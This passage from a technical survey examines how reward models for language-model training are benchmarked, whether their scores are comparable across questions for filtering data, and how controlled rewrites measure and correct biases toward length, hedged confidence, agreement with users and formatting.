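Averages from different papers are not always comparable, mainly because papers handle the Ties subset differently. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves it out, while *VERA* (2026), a paper on training LLM judges, replaces its margin test with a simple choice of the best answer. An average can also hide large changes in individual subsets. In *VERA*, further training raised the larger judge's average from 67.1% to 67.4% while its safety accuracy fell from 81.1% to 57.3%.

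### Preference Proxy Evaluations

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark with two datasets. The human-preference dataset contains 16,038 votes from 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena. In each vote, a person compared answers from two of 20 strong language models. Excluding ties, the reward model Athene-RM-70B agreed with 66.6% of the votes.

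The correctness set uses prompts from five public tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions, all of which a program can grade. For each of 2,555 prompts, a single language model wrote 32 answers, so the wrong answers contain the model's natural mistakes, not planted ones. Given one right and one wrong answer to the same prompt, Athene-RM-70B scored the right one higher 69% of the time.

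Frick and colleagues dropped prompts on which all 32 answers were right or all were wrong, because a reward model cannot pick a better answer there. But those prompts matter a great deal for pointwise use, because when every answer is wrong, a user needs a score that is low in absolute terms, which a ranking cannot provide.

They used the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to measure how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The curve plots the share of right answers that score above a threshold against the share of wrong answers that do, as the threshold falls. The area under it, the ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one.

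A measure built on a common threshold looks like a test of pointwise scoring. Before calculating it, however, Frick and colleagues rescaled the scores for each prompt:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score for the prompt) / (highest score for the prompt − lowest score for the prompt)

The per-question constant cancels above and below the line. (The rescaling preserves the order of the answers, so it would make no difference to a separate curve for each prompt. They presumably drew one curve for many prompts together.) The effect is easy to see with the earlier scores for questions A and B, if the better answer to each is right and the worse one is wrong:

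| Scores | A, right | A, wrong | B, right | B, wrong | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 75% |
| After adding 2 to B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| After adding 4 to B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 75% |
| Any of these, rescaled | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Rescaling removes the constants' effect on the area under the ROC curve, so this benchmark's ROC measure tests only how well scores separate answers to the same question. Peng and colleagues calculated a ROC measure for WildReward that compared answers from different conversations without rescaling the scores.

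### Which measures predict useful reward models

Frick and colleagues also tested which benchmark measures predict how useful a reward model is for training. They used each of nine reward models to choose training pairs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers, trained a copy of the model on each set, and put the copies on Chatbot Arena. In six days, users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model had written which answer. Four of the nine copies finished slightly below the original model, but within the margin of error.

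Accuracy on the human-preference set predicted these results best, with a correlation of about 0.77. Measures of how well a reward model ranks whole language models had almost no correlation with the votes. On the correctness set, the ROC measure was the most consistent predictor. Among these nine models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results.

This evidence is limited. With nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many combinations of measures and topics before naming the best. The human-preference set and the final votes also came from the same website, so some of the agreement may reflect its users' tastes.

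In a larger test of best-of-n selection, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to each prompt, using prompts from seven public tests. The reward models' average RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected. The reward models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation, and the answers came from a language model chosen to be weak so that there would be enough bad answers to avoid. The result is still good evidence that the benchmark measures something useful, at least for choosing among answers to the same question.

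The link between benchmark scores and results was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Nine reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all raised the average to about 60. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised it only to 54.5, although it had the highest best-of-n result of the 17. Malik and colleagues attribute the small gain mainly to that reward model being built from a different language model than the one in training.

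### Margins as probabilities

Accuracy shows whether the right answer came first but not whether the margin was appropriate. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested this for the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They left out Ties and converted the four scores for each remaining prompt into probabilities of being the best answer, using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items:

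P(answer i is best) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4))

The paper's appendix prints this formula without the exponentials, presumably as shorthand, since reward scores can be negative. Scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 and −1.0 give probabilities of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. Doubling the scores would raise the first probability to 86%, so this test, unlike accuracy, depends on the unit of the scale. Adding a constant to all four scores would not change the probabilities.

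Thies and colleagues then sorted the predictions for all answers into ten bins by probability and calculated the expected calibration error. A bin where the predictions average 85% but only 60% of the answers are right has a gap of 25 points. For benchmarks of pairs, *RewardUQ* (2026) counts every pair in both orders, with opposite labels, so that the test also covers predictions about the losing answer.

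Models with low calibration error tended to have high accuracy. Calibration tracked performance most closely on Focus and Safety, and least closely on math and instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is a poorer guide in math because a small slip can make an answer completely wrong. Margins therefore call for the most caution where answers are strictly right or wrong.

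A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Exactly a quarter of the answers are right, so a model that gave all four answers the same score would predict 25% every time and have an error of zero. The test compares the model's probabilities with verified labels, whereas Bradley–Terry training fits them to people's choices. If 40% of people choose a fluent wrong answer, a model that predicts this correctly will look underconfident on the benchmark.

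These results are for the models' raw scores. Peng and colleagues measured WildReward's calibration error only after fitting a curve, so their result is not comparable with these.

### Accuracy, calibration and pointwise use

A common objection to these benchmarks is that they reward ranking and ignore calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* argues that a reliable reward model needs calibrated confidence as well as high accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* adds that uses such as blocking unsafe answers require a separate calibration step. The benchmarks also give no credit for information beyond a single score per answer. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a model that produces a distribution of scores for each answer, but they averaged each distribution into one score to run five standard benchmarks, including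 RewardBench 2 and Preference Proxy Evaluations.

The objection is right about accuracy, although the results of Thies and colleagues suggest that accurate models usually have better-calibrated margins too. But it misses a problem with pointwise use. Adding calibration error to every leaderboard would test the margins between answers to the same question, but it wouldn't detect the random constants from the start of this section. High benchmark scores are good evidence that a model can pick the best of several answers to a question, but very weak evidence that a score of 1.7 means the same thing on two questions. A model with higher accuracy on pairs can even be worse at selecting from a pool of answers to many questions.

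Benchmark makers could test this with the answers they already have. RewardBench 2 labels each answer right or wrong, and conventional reward models score each one separately. Benchmark makers could use the raw scores to calculate how often a right answer outscores a wrong answer to a different question. They would need to do this within each domain, because an answer labeled wrong in the Focus domain may still be accurate. They would also need to add prompts for which every answer is wrong.

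## Experiments that compare scores across different questions

Experiments since 2022 suggest that scores from different questions are often at least partly comparable, but training on pairs doesn't guarantee that one threshold can work for many questions.

### GopherCite and the option to decline

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a question-answering system from DeepMind. GopherCite sent each question to Google Search, and a language model with 280 billion parameters wrote up to 64 candidate answers, each with a word-for-word quote from one of the pages found. A reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the candidates. If the best score was below a threshold, which was the same for every question, the system replied "I don't know".

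Raters counted an answer as good if it was a reasonable reply and the quote was enough to support it. Without the threshold, 80% of the answers were good on 115 short factual questions from a dataset called Natural Questions, and 67% were good on 121 questions from the forum "Explain Like I'm Five". With the threshold set so that the system attempted about 70% of the questions, these figures rose to about 90% and 80%. Converting the percentages to approximate counts shows what the threshold removed:

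| | Natural Questions | Explain Like I'm Five |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers with no threshold | 92 of 115 | 81 of 121 |
| Good answers among those attempted | 72 of 80 | 68 of 85 |
| Good answers withheld | 20 | 13 |
| Bad answers withheld | 15 | 23 |

On Natural Questions, the system withheld about two-thirds of its bad answers and about a fifth of its good ones. Declining questions at random would have withheld similar shares of both, so the scores must have been at least roughly comparable between questions. The reward threshold also worked better than a threshold on the probability the language model assigned to its answer.

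This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pairwise training. GopherCite's reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs, but it also learned to predict whether each answer was both reasonable and supported. Those labels may have helped make its scores comparable across questions, and they use the same standard as the test. The test sets were also small, so the 80% figure has a 90% confidence interval of about six points either side. Menick and colleagues plotted the results of many thresholds on the test questions, so their curves show how well the scores ranked those questions, but not whether a threshold chosen in advance would work on new ones.

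A high score did not mean that an answer was true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers reasonable and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan.

### Predicting the average score from the question

If training left the constants completely random, nothing about a question would predict how high its answers score. Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested this with 4,000 prompts, 1,000 each from general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding. Five language models each wrote 32 answers to every prompt, and the researchers averaged the reward model's scores over each set of 32.

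They then trained a linear predictor to estimate this average without seeing any of the answers. Its only input was an embedding of the prompt, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. The predictor learned from half of the prompts, and the researchers tested it on the other half using R², the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

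For the OpenAssistant reward model, the predictor explained 46% to 59% of the variance in average scores, depending on which language model wrote the answers. It explained less within a single category, ranging from 19% for one language model's answers in mathematics to 50% for another's in coding. All three reward models in the study were trained on pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry loss, which does not constrain the constant added to each question's scores.

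Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest two reasons a shared scale might arise, but call both speculative. Preference datasets usually contain many prompts with only a few answers each, so using one scale for every prompt may help the network generalize. Some answers, such as refusals, may also get low scores in training regardless of the prompt, which would give different prompts a common low point.

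Scores can be predictable even if the scale does not track quality, because the constant can depend on the question. Suppose a reward model added 5 points to every answer to a coding question. Preference pairs would not reveal this, and the average scores would probably become easier to predict, since a prompt's embedding clearly indicates whether it is about code. But a poor coding answer could outscore an excellent answer about history. Differences between categories alone can also produce a good overall fit. For GRM-2B, another of the three reward models, the predictor explained little of the variance within mathematics for four of the five language models, yet the overall fit was good because the mathematics scores fell in a narrow part of the full range.

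The researchers also used the predictor for routing, which means choosing a language model for each prompt before any of them answers. This worked better than sending every prompt in a category to the model with the best average in that category. But routing doesn't test the shared scale either. The router compares predicted scores for the same prompt, so any constant added to all of that prompt's scores cancels out.

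To test whether a question's average score tracks the quality of its answers, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski correlated it with the question's average human rating on HelpSteer. The correlation was 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the reward model, but part of this comes from scoring the same answers that people rated. When they took the average score from half of a question's answers and the average rating from the other half, the correlation fell to 0.22 to 0.31. The average ratings of the two halves correlated at only 0.38 with each other, so the scores did fairly well given how noisy the ratings were.

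The same split test on Reddit posts, with votes in place of ratings, gave correlations of 0.00 to 0.09 for the reward models and 0.54 for the votes. The reward models' averages therefore contained almost no information about which posts had attracted highly voted answers. But votes also depend on how many people see a post, and the text that a reward model scores does not include that information.

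### Keeping the top 30% of a mixed pool

A more practical test is to pool the answers to many questions, keep the highest-scoring ones and check how people rated them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski call this protocol Poolwise. Their main pool contained 1,512 answers from HelpSteer, four to each of 378 questions. One annotator had rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The researchers kept the 454 highest-scoring answers, or 30% of the pool, and averaged their helpfulness ratings.

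The study tested six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Keeping answers at random would give an average rating of 2.83, and keeping the answers with the highest ratings would give 3.73. To see how much the differences between questions mattered, the study also centred the scores by subtracting each question's mean score, calculated from 12 extra answers by two small language models.

| Reward model | Trained on | Average rating with raw scores | Change after centring | Kept answers replaced |
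|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |
| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Pairs | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward | Pairs | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu 3 | Pairs | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |

Raw scores achieved 41% to 56% of the possible gain over random selection. Centring reduced the average rating for all six models, although it left the order of answers to each question exactly as it was. The loss must therefore come from choosing answers to the wrong questions. It also equals a simple product:

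change in average rating = share replaced × (average rating of new answers − average rating of removed answers)

With Skywork-Reward-V2, centring replaced half of the kept answers. The new answers had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced, so the average rating of the kept answers changed by 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. Across the six models, centring meant that 29 to 102 fewer of the kept answers came from the third of questions with the best-rated answers, and 28 to 91 more came from the third with the worst-rated answers.

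The results for the models trained on pairs are the most informative because their loss did not determine the constants, yet removing the constants made their selections worse. Some of what these models learned about differences between questions was therefore real. The models trained on ratings selected slightly better answers, but this is weak evidence that training on ratings works better, because ArmoRM and DPA had trained on HelpSteer's own ratings.

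To find out what limited the raw scores, the researchers kept each model's order within every question but used the human ratings to decide how many answers to take from each question. This would have raised the average rating of the selected answers by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order within questions too would have added only about 0.04 to 0.06. Almost all of the possible improvement was therefore in comparisons between questions. Some of that improvement is unattainable, however, because each answer had a single, noisy rating that no model could predict exactly.

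A fixed correction based on the extra answers did not help much. The researchers used half of the questions to fit a formula that gave separate weights to the centred score and the extra answers' average score. On the other half, selecting answers with this formula instead of raw scores changed their average rating by between −0.011 and +0.018.

Other scorers had similar results. WildReward, the model trained on users' reactions, selected answers with an average rating of 3.24, no better than those the conventional models selected, and lost 0.17 after centring. Of the two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 selected answers with an average rating of 3.23 and lost 0.10 after centring, while Claude Haiku 5.5 selected answers with an average of 3.26 and lost 0.22.

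The researchers repeated the experiment on IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check. Centring reduced the share of selected answers that followed every instruction by 6 to 11 percentage points across the six reward models. This happened because centring hides much of the difference between the 218 prompts (of 541) where all six candidate answers passed the check and the 54 where all six failed. A good filter should take many answers from the first group and none from the second. On a set of news summaries, centring lowered the average quality for five of the six models and made almost no difference for ArmoRM.

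Centring does less harm when human ratings hardly differ between questions, as on HelpSteer2. There, centring on the two available answers to each question slightly raised the overall rank correlation between scores and ratings for four of the six models. On HelpSteer it lowered the correlation for all six, for example from 0.45 to 0.34 for Skywork-Reward-V2. Even on HelpSteer2, the top-scoring 30% of answers had a lower average rating after centring, by 0.01 to 0.24 points.

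### Training with and without question averages

Released reward models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show what causes good selection across questions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore trained their own models on HelpSteer ratings, changing only the part of the loss that depends on each question's average. One version used the correct averages, another used averages shuffled between questions, and a third left out this part of the loss.

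All three versions used the same answers to 5,239 questions and the same settings. The researchers trained each version five times at two sizes, then had it select the top 30% of answers to 1,123 new questions. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.85.

| Parameters | Question averages in training | Average rating of selected answers | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
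| 1.7 billion | Shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Left out | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Shuffled | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | Left out | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At both sizes, the version trained without the averages was the most accurate on pairs but selected worse answers than the version trained with the correct averages. At 1.7 billion parameters, its selected answers were worse by 0.118 points (95% confidence interval 0.072 to 0.160), and they were worse in all five runs. Choosing between these models by pair accuracy would therefore mean choosing the wrong one for filtering a pool. The experiment doesn't suggest that accuracy is harmful, because the differences in pair accuracy are under one point.

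The experiment also supports the idea that a partly useful scale can arise without any training signal for it. Selection was far better than random even when the model was trained without the averages, and picking the better answers to each question explains only part of this. In a related set of runs, trained on HelpSteer2 pairs, centring reduced the average rating from 3.18 to 3.02 for a version that was also trained without the averages. Its constants therefore contained useful information that its loss did not train it to learn.

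Those related runs included an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At 1.7 billion parameters, the answers it selected from a pool had an average rating of 3.04, clearly below the 3.22 for a regression model trained on the ratings of the same answers. When the two models chose the best of four answers to each question, the difference was 0.016 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Benchmark accuracy didn't identify the best filter among released models. In a comparison of nine scorers, the one with the highest RewardBench accuracy selected answers rated 0.04 to 0.09 points lower than those the best scorer selected. The difference is fairly small, and benchmark accuracy is still much better than nothing for choosing a filter. But a developer who has ratings for answers to many questions can directly test how well each scorer selects answers.

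### Scores cluster by question

The raw scores work even though differences between questions account for more of their variation than they do for human ratings. On HelpSteer2, these differences accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores, compared with about 0% for human ratings. On HelpSteer, they accounted for 45% to 65% for 18 scorers, compared with 26% for human ratings.

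Noise in the human ratings explains some of the gap between the models and the annotators on HelpSteer. Random errors by annotators add variation within questions, which lowers the measured share of variation between questions. After correcting for this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the human share at 32% to 55%, depending on how reliable they assume the ratings to be. At 55%, most of the gap would disappear. But the same correction leaves the human share on HelpSteer2 close to zero. Either the models exaggerate the differences between those questions, or the annotators graded relative to each question and so removed real differences.

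Much of the clustering does not depend on how well an answer fits its question. When the researchers replaced every question with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond," the scores of answers to the same original question still clustered strongly, presumably because those answers share a topic and style. But on HelpSteer, the correlation between average scores and average human ratings fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. Strong clustering is therefore not evidence that a model's scores reflect which questions received better answers.

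Question length may cause errors in these comparisons. When the researchers split the single-turn questions in HelpSteer2 into halves by length, all 17 released models they tested gave lower average scores to answers to the longer questions. The gap ranged from 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings showed no clear difference. A filter based on these scores would tend to keep fewer answers to long questions, even if people found those answers just as helpful.

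### Moving a threshold to new data

A filter that keeps the top 30% of answers sets a new score threshold for each pool. Using a fixed threshold is harder because it has to work on answers that weren't used to choose it. For each of six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose the threshold that kept 30% of the answers to half of the HelpSteer questions. On the other half, these thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the answers. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46% to 60% for five of the models and 32% to 33% for the older Skywork model.

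This doesn't necessarily mean that the threshold failed, because a fixed standard should accept more answers if the answers in HelpSteer2 were better. The average rating of accepted answers was also about the same (3.19 to 3.39, compared with 3.17 to 3.38 on the original half). But the share of accepted answers rated below 2 rose from 0.4–3% to 3–9%. For four of the six models, the increase was less than five percentage points.

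A fixed threshold can therefore preserve average quality fairly well on new data even though the number of answers that pass and the rate of bad answers among them may change. Anyone who needs a dataset of a certain size or a very low rate of bad answers should check the threshold on a sample of the new data.

Better selection may also fail to produce a better language model. The researchers filtered one pool twice, once with raw scores and once with centred scores, and trained a language model on each resulting set. Neither model clearly won in head-to-head comparisons scored by LLM judges. However, the test was too weak to show whether the choice of filter matters, because neither model was clearly better than the one the researchers had started from, and the judges' verdicts often changed with the order of the answers.

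### Thresholds in data filtering

Developers use reward scores to filter training data, usually because rating thousands of answers by hand would cost too much. In a simple case, *LLMSR@XLLM25* (2025), a paper on training small models to reason in a structured way, scores computer-written examples of reasoning with an existing reward model and keeps those that score above zero.

For a model trained on pairs, zero makes sense as a threshold only if someone has set the zero point, as OpenAI did with its human-written summaries, or has checked a sample of examples on either side of it. The paper scores each piece of reasoning under two versions of the prompt, one with worked examples and one without. Each version can have its own constant, so the same threshold may be stricter for one than for the other. However, all the examples use the same instruction template, which probably makes their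 constants more alike than those in a mixed pool.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, had Llama 3 models write 4 million prompts along with the answers, and offered several ready-made filters for the results. Some filters keep an answer if its raw reward is above a fixed value. Others use a reward difference:

reward difference = score of the answer − score of the base model's answer to the same prompt

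The base model here is Llama 3 before it learned to follow instructions. On HelpSteer, the raw score worked better, although subtracting the base model's score removes the constant and so looks safer in theory. Subtracting the score of a single extra answer to each HelpSteer question lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.08 to 0.33 points.

A raw threshold is probably better for collecting the most helpful answers, but the reward difference may be better for finding answers that teach a model more. Magpie's data are for training a base model, and an answer far better than anything the base model would write may teach it more than an excellent answer to an easy question. Helpfulness ratings don't measure how much a model learns from an answer.

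Other developers avoid a single fixed threshold. For *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a small LLM judge, the developers filtered four training datasets with ArmoRM, using a separate threshold for each. They chose the thresholds by training on the filtered data and measuring the results, and found that the effect of filtering varied between datasets. This takes more work, but it deals well with the problem that the same threshold can keep 30% of one dataset and 60% of another.

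When Meta filtered training data for Llama 3, it counted examples with reward scores in the top quarter as high quality. This rule doesn't depend on where zero falls on the scale, but if the scores for some questions include a larger added constant, answers to those questions are more likely to pass. Meta also had a Llama 3 model grade each example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the grades and reward scores often disagreed, and that keeping examples that passed either test identified the most high-quality examples on an internal test set, which is some evidence against relying on reward scores alone.

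A shared threshold can also change a dataset's mix of topics. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, used reward scores to filter prompts written by a language model. They sampled several answers to each prompt and used the lowest answer score as the prompt's score, reasoning that a good prompt shouldn't produce bad answers. They noticed that applying one threshold to all prompts shifted the mix of topics, because scores were distributed differently in each topic.

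The researchers solved this by comparing only related prompts. The language model wrote 32 new prompts from each pair of example prompts on the same topic, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. This preserves the mix of topics while comparing scores from different questions. If prompts in the low-scoring topics really were worse, the method loses some useful information, as centring did on HelpSteer. It is still sensible for a general-purpose dataset, which needs to cover low-scoring topics too.

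## Controlled tests of what raises a score besides quality

The reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested gave lower average scores to answers to longer questions, but question length may not be the cause, because longer questions may also be harder or cover different topics. To find a cause, researchers change one feature of an answer, keep the content the same, and measure how much the score changes.

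### How a careless rewrite misleads

Suppose someone wants to know whether a reward model favours a cheerful tone, and compares the average scores of cheerful and gloomy answers. If the gloomy answers also contain more typos, the difference includes the effect of the typos, however many answers there are. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, therefore define the effect of a feature by comparing two versions of each answer that differ in nothing else:

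effect = average of [r(x, answer with the feature) − r(x, answer without it)]

Usually only one version of an answer exists, so researchers ask a language model to write the other. But these rewrites tend to change more than the instruction asks for. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, even when asked to change something else.

If a reward model subtracts 1 point for typos but its scores don't depend on tone, a gloomy answer with typos might score 1.0. Rewriting the answer to be cheerful also removes the typos and raises the score to 2.0, so tone seems to be worth a whole point. Reber and colleagues rewrite the cheerful version back into a gloomy one and compare the two rewrites. Both are free of typos and score 2.0, so the measured effect of tone is correctly zero.

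They prove that this works on average if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score adds to the feature's effect. Length is a difficult case because language models often add information when they lengthen an answer and have to leave some out when they shorten it.

### Length, confidence and agreement with the user

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent tests, which cover three Skywork reward models (including the leader on RewardBench 2), one from Ai2, and an older one based on the DeBERTa network.

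For the length test, a language model wrote 100 solutions to each problem in a set of grade-school maths problems. The researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had the language model expand the correct solutions to an average of 477 words, and checked how often the original and expanded versions outscored the same incorrect solution.

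The other two tests used about 27,000 questions with known answers, taken from four sets. To test expressed confidence, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. To test agreement, they left the answers unchanged and added a sentence to the question, in the user's voice, suggesting a wrong answer. They counted only questions that the reward model had got right without the suggestion.

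| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct solution | Accuracy, long correct solution | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Agreement with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |
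| Ai2, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards long answers, but the four newer models are biased towards short ones. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had selected to remove the preference for length. On RewardBench 2, however, all five models tended to give longer answers higher scores, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. The tasks differ, so both results may be right, but someone who relied on the correlations would have corrected the newer models' maths scores in the wrong direction.

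The length test doesn't fully isolate length, because the instruction for the long version asked for more explanation and context as well as more words. Some of the lower scores may be due to padding or to mistakes in the added steps.

Fein and colleagues accept that a direct correct answer may deserve a higher score than a hedged one, but they object that confidence often outweighs correctness. On the maths questions, the Skywork Llama model scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. It also always scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version, whether or not it could otherwise identify the correct answer.

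DeBERTa's 63% in the agreement test probably overstates its bias. When the user suggested the right answer, the model favoured that answer only 60% of the time, although it always did so without the suggestion. Adding any sentence to the question may disturb its scores. The Ai2 model is a clearer case of bias, since it favoured the user's answer more than 99% of the time when the user was right and 58% of the time when the user was wrong.

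### Formatting and familiar style

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) wrote a right and a wrong answer to each of the 1,327 prompts in *RM-Bench*, the best-known test of formatting. They made a short version of each answer, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. They compared every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one.

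A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate in all nine combinations. The best model at the time, an early Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, was right 89.0% of the time when the right answer had the more elaborate style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. In the last case, its accuracy was only 28.4% on maths and 30.7% on code. One of the 20 best models had the opposite bias and did better when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style (69.4% against 57.5%).

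These figures combine the effects of formatting, length and detail. Removing the Markdown was meant to leave the content unchanged, but it shortened the right answers to safety prompts from an average of 385 tokens to 172. In the chat prompts, the short versions averaged 40 tokens and the detailed ones 351, so the short versions must have left out a lot.

Fein and colleagues also looked for a preference for the style of particular language models. They measured how typical an answer was of a language model *m*:

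typicality = log-probability per byte under *m* − median of the same quantity under the other language models

They calculated this for 4,800 answers and ten language models, and correlated it with the reward scores. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute size, but all five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Such a preference could distort comparisons between AI systems. But this was not a controlled test, because nobody rewrote an answer in another model's style, so the answers that resembled Qwen's may simply have been better.

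### Removing a bias from inside the network

Fein and colleagues' correction method changes the hidden state before the last layer turns it into a score. To correct for length, they average the hidden states of many long answers, subtract the average for the concise versions, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *p* that represents length. For each new answer, they then remove the part of the hidden state *h* that lies along this direction:

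h′ = h − α × (p · h) × p

With α = 1, the correction removes the whole component. If the component has a size of 2.0 and the last layer gives that direction a weight of −0.5, length was contributing −1.0 to the score, so the correction raises the score by 1.0. The method needs no retraining and works on a single answer.

| Reward model | Concise minus long accuracy, before | After | Accuracy lost to hedging, before | After |
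|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | −34.2 | −0.8 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 11.8 | 3.0 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 13.9 | 3.1 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 7.5 | 5.5 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 25.0 | 6.4 | 22.6 | 0.5 |

The method also reduced a bias towards answers in certain positions in a list of options, though not in every model. Applying the length, hedging and position corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

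The length correction helps less in practice than the table suggests. When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to each of 807 maths problems, it raised their average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, and the accuracy of the other four models changed by 0.2 points or less. Ordinary solutions to a problem probably differ much less in length than the rewritten ones.

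A correction can also remove useful information. In another test, the researchers added a "low", "medium" or "high" confidence label to each correct answer and checked whether the reward model favoured higher labels on questions it could answer. A full-strength correction for confidence raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Skywork Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork Llama model. At half strength, the Llama model's correlation stayed at 0.35.

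The correction worked poorly on the tendency to agree with the user. For the larger Skywork Qwen model, it cut agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0% on one set of questions. But on questions the model had got wrong by itself, it also cut agreement with correct suggestions from 57.0% to 16.8%. For the Ai2 model, agreement with wrong suggestions on maths questions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. The network seems to represent agreement with correct and wrong suggestions in much the same way, so removing a single direction affects both. Fein and colleagues also consider the preference for familiar styles too entangled with content for this kind of correction.

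### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Features such as length and confidence often occur together, so suppressing one may increase the influence of another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this by training a language model with 3 billion parameters on scores from the Skywork Llama model, minus a penalty for length:

adjusted score = r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

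Four copies were trained at each of three length-penalty strengths (λ = 0, 4 and 8). Average length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest, as intended. But the language model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Both stayed at their original levels without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, and agreement with the user didn't change significantly.

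The researchers conclude that the training pressure moved from length to confidence. This is plausible, since hedges add words and lower the score. But shorter answers also leave less room to work out a fact, which could explain some of the lost accuracy. The experiment used one small language model, one reward model and a cruder correction than Fein and colleagues use.

The paper also proves, more generally, that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or went too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof constructs cases with identical test results but different outcomes once a language model learns from the corrected scores. The remedy is to use the corrected reward model to select new answers or train on them, then measure confidence and agreement as well as length and accuracy. None of the 30 published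 corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with all of this evidence.

This is less of a problem for someone who only scores existing answers, because a fixed test set can be informative if it resembles those answers. The choice of measure still matters. An earlier method by Huang and colleagues reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across pooled answers to many prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation became negative for all four newer reward models, and for three of them it was stronger than before the correction.

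### A polished false answer

Factual error is a different problem from a bias towards style. Without a reference answer, a reward model can judge facts only from what it learned in training. Its training labels may not help much, because raters often can't check every claim either.

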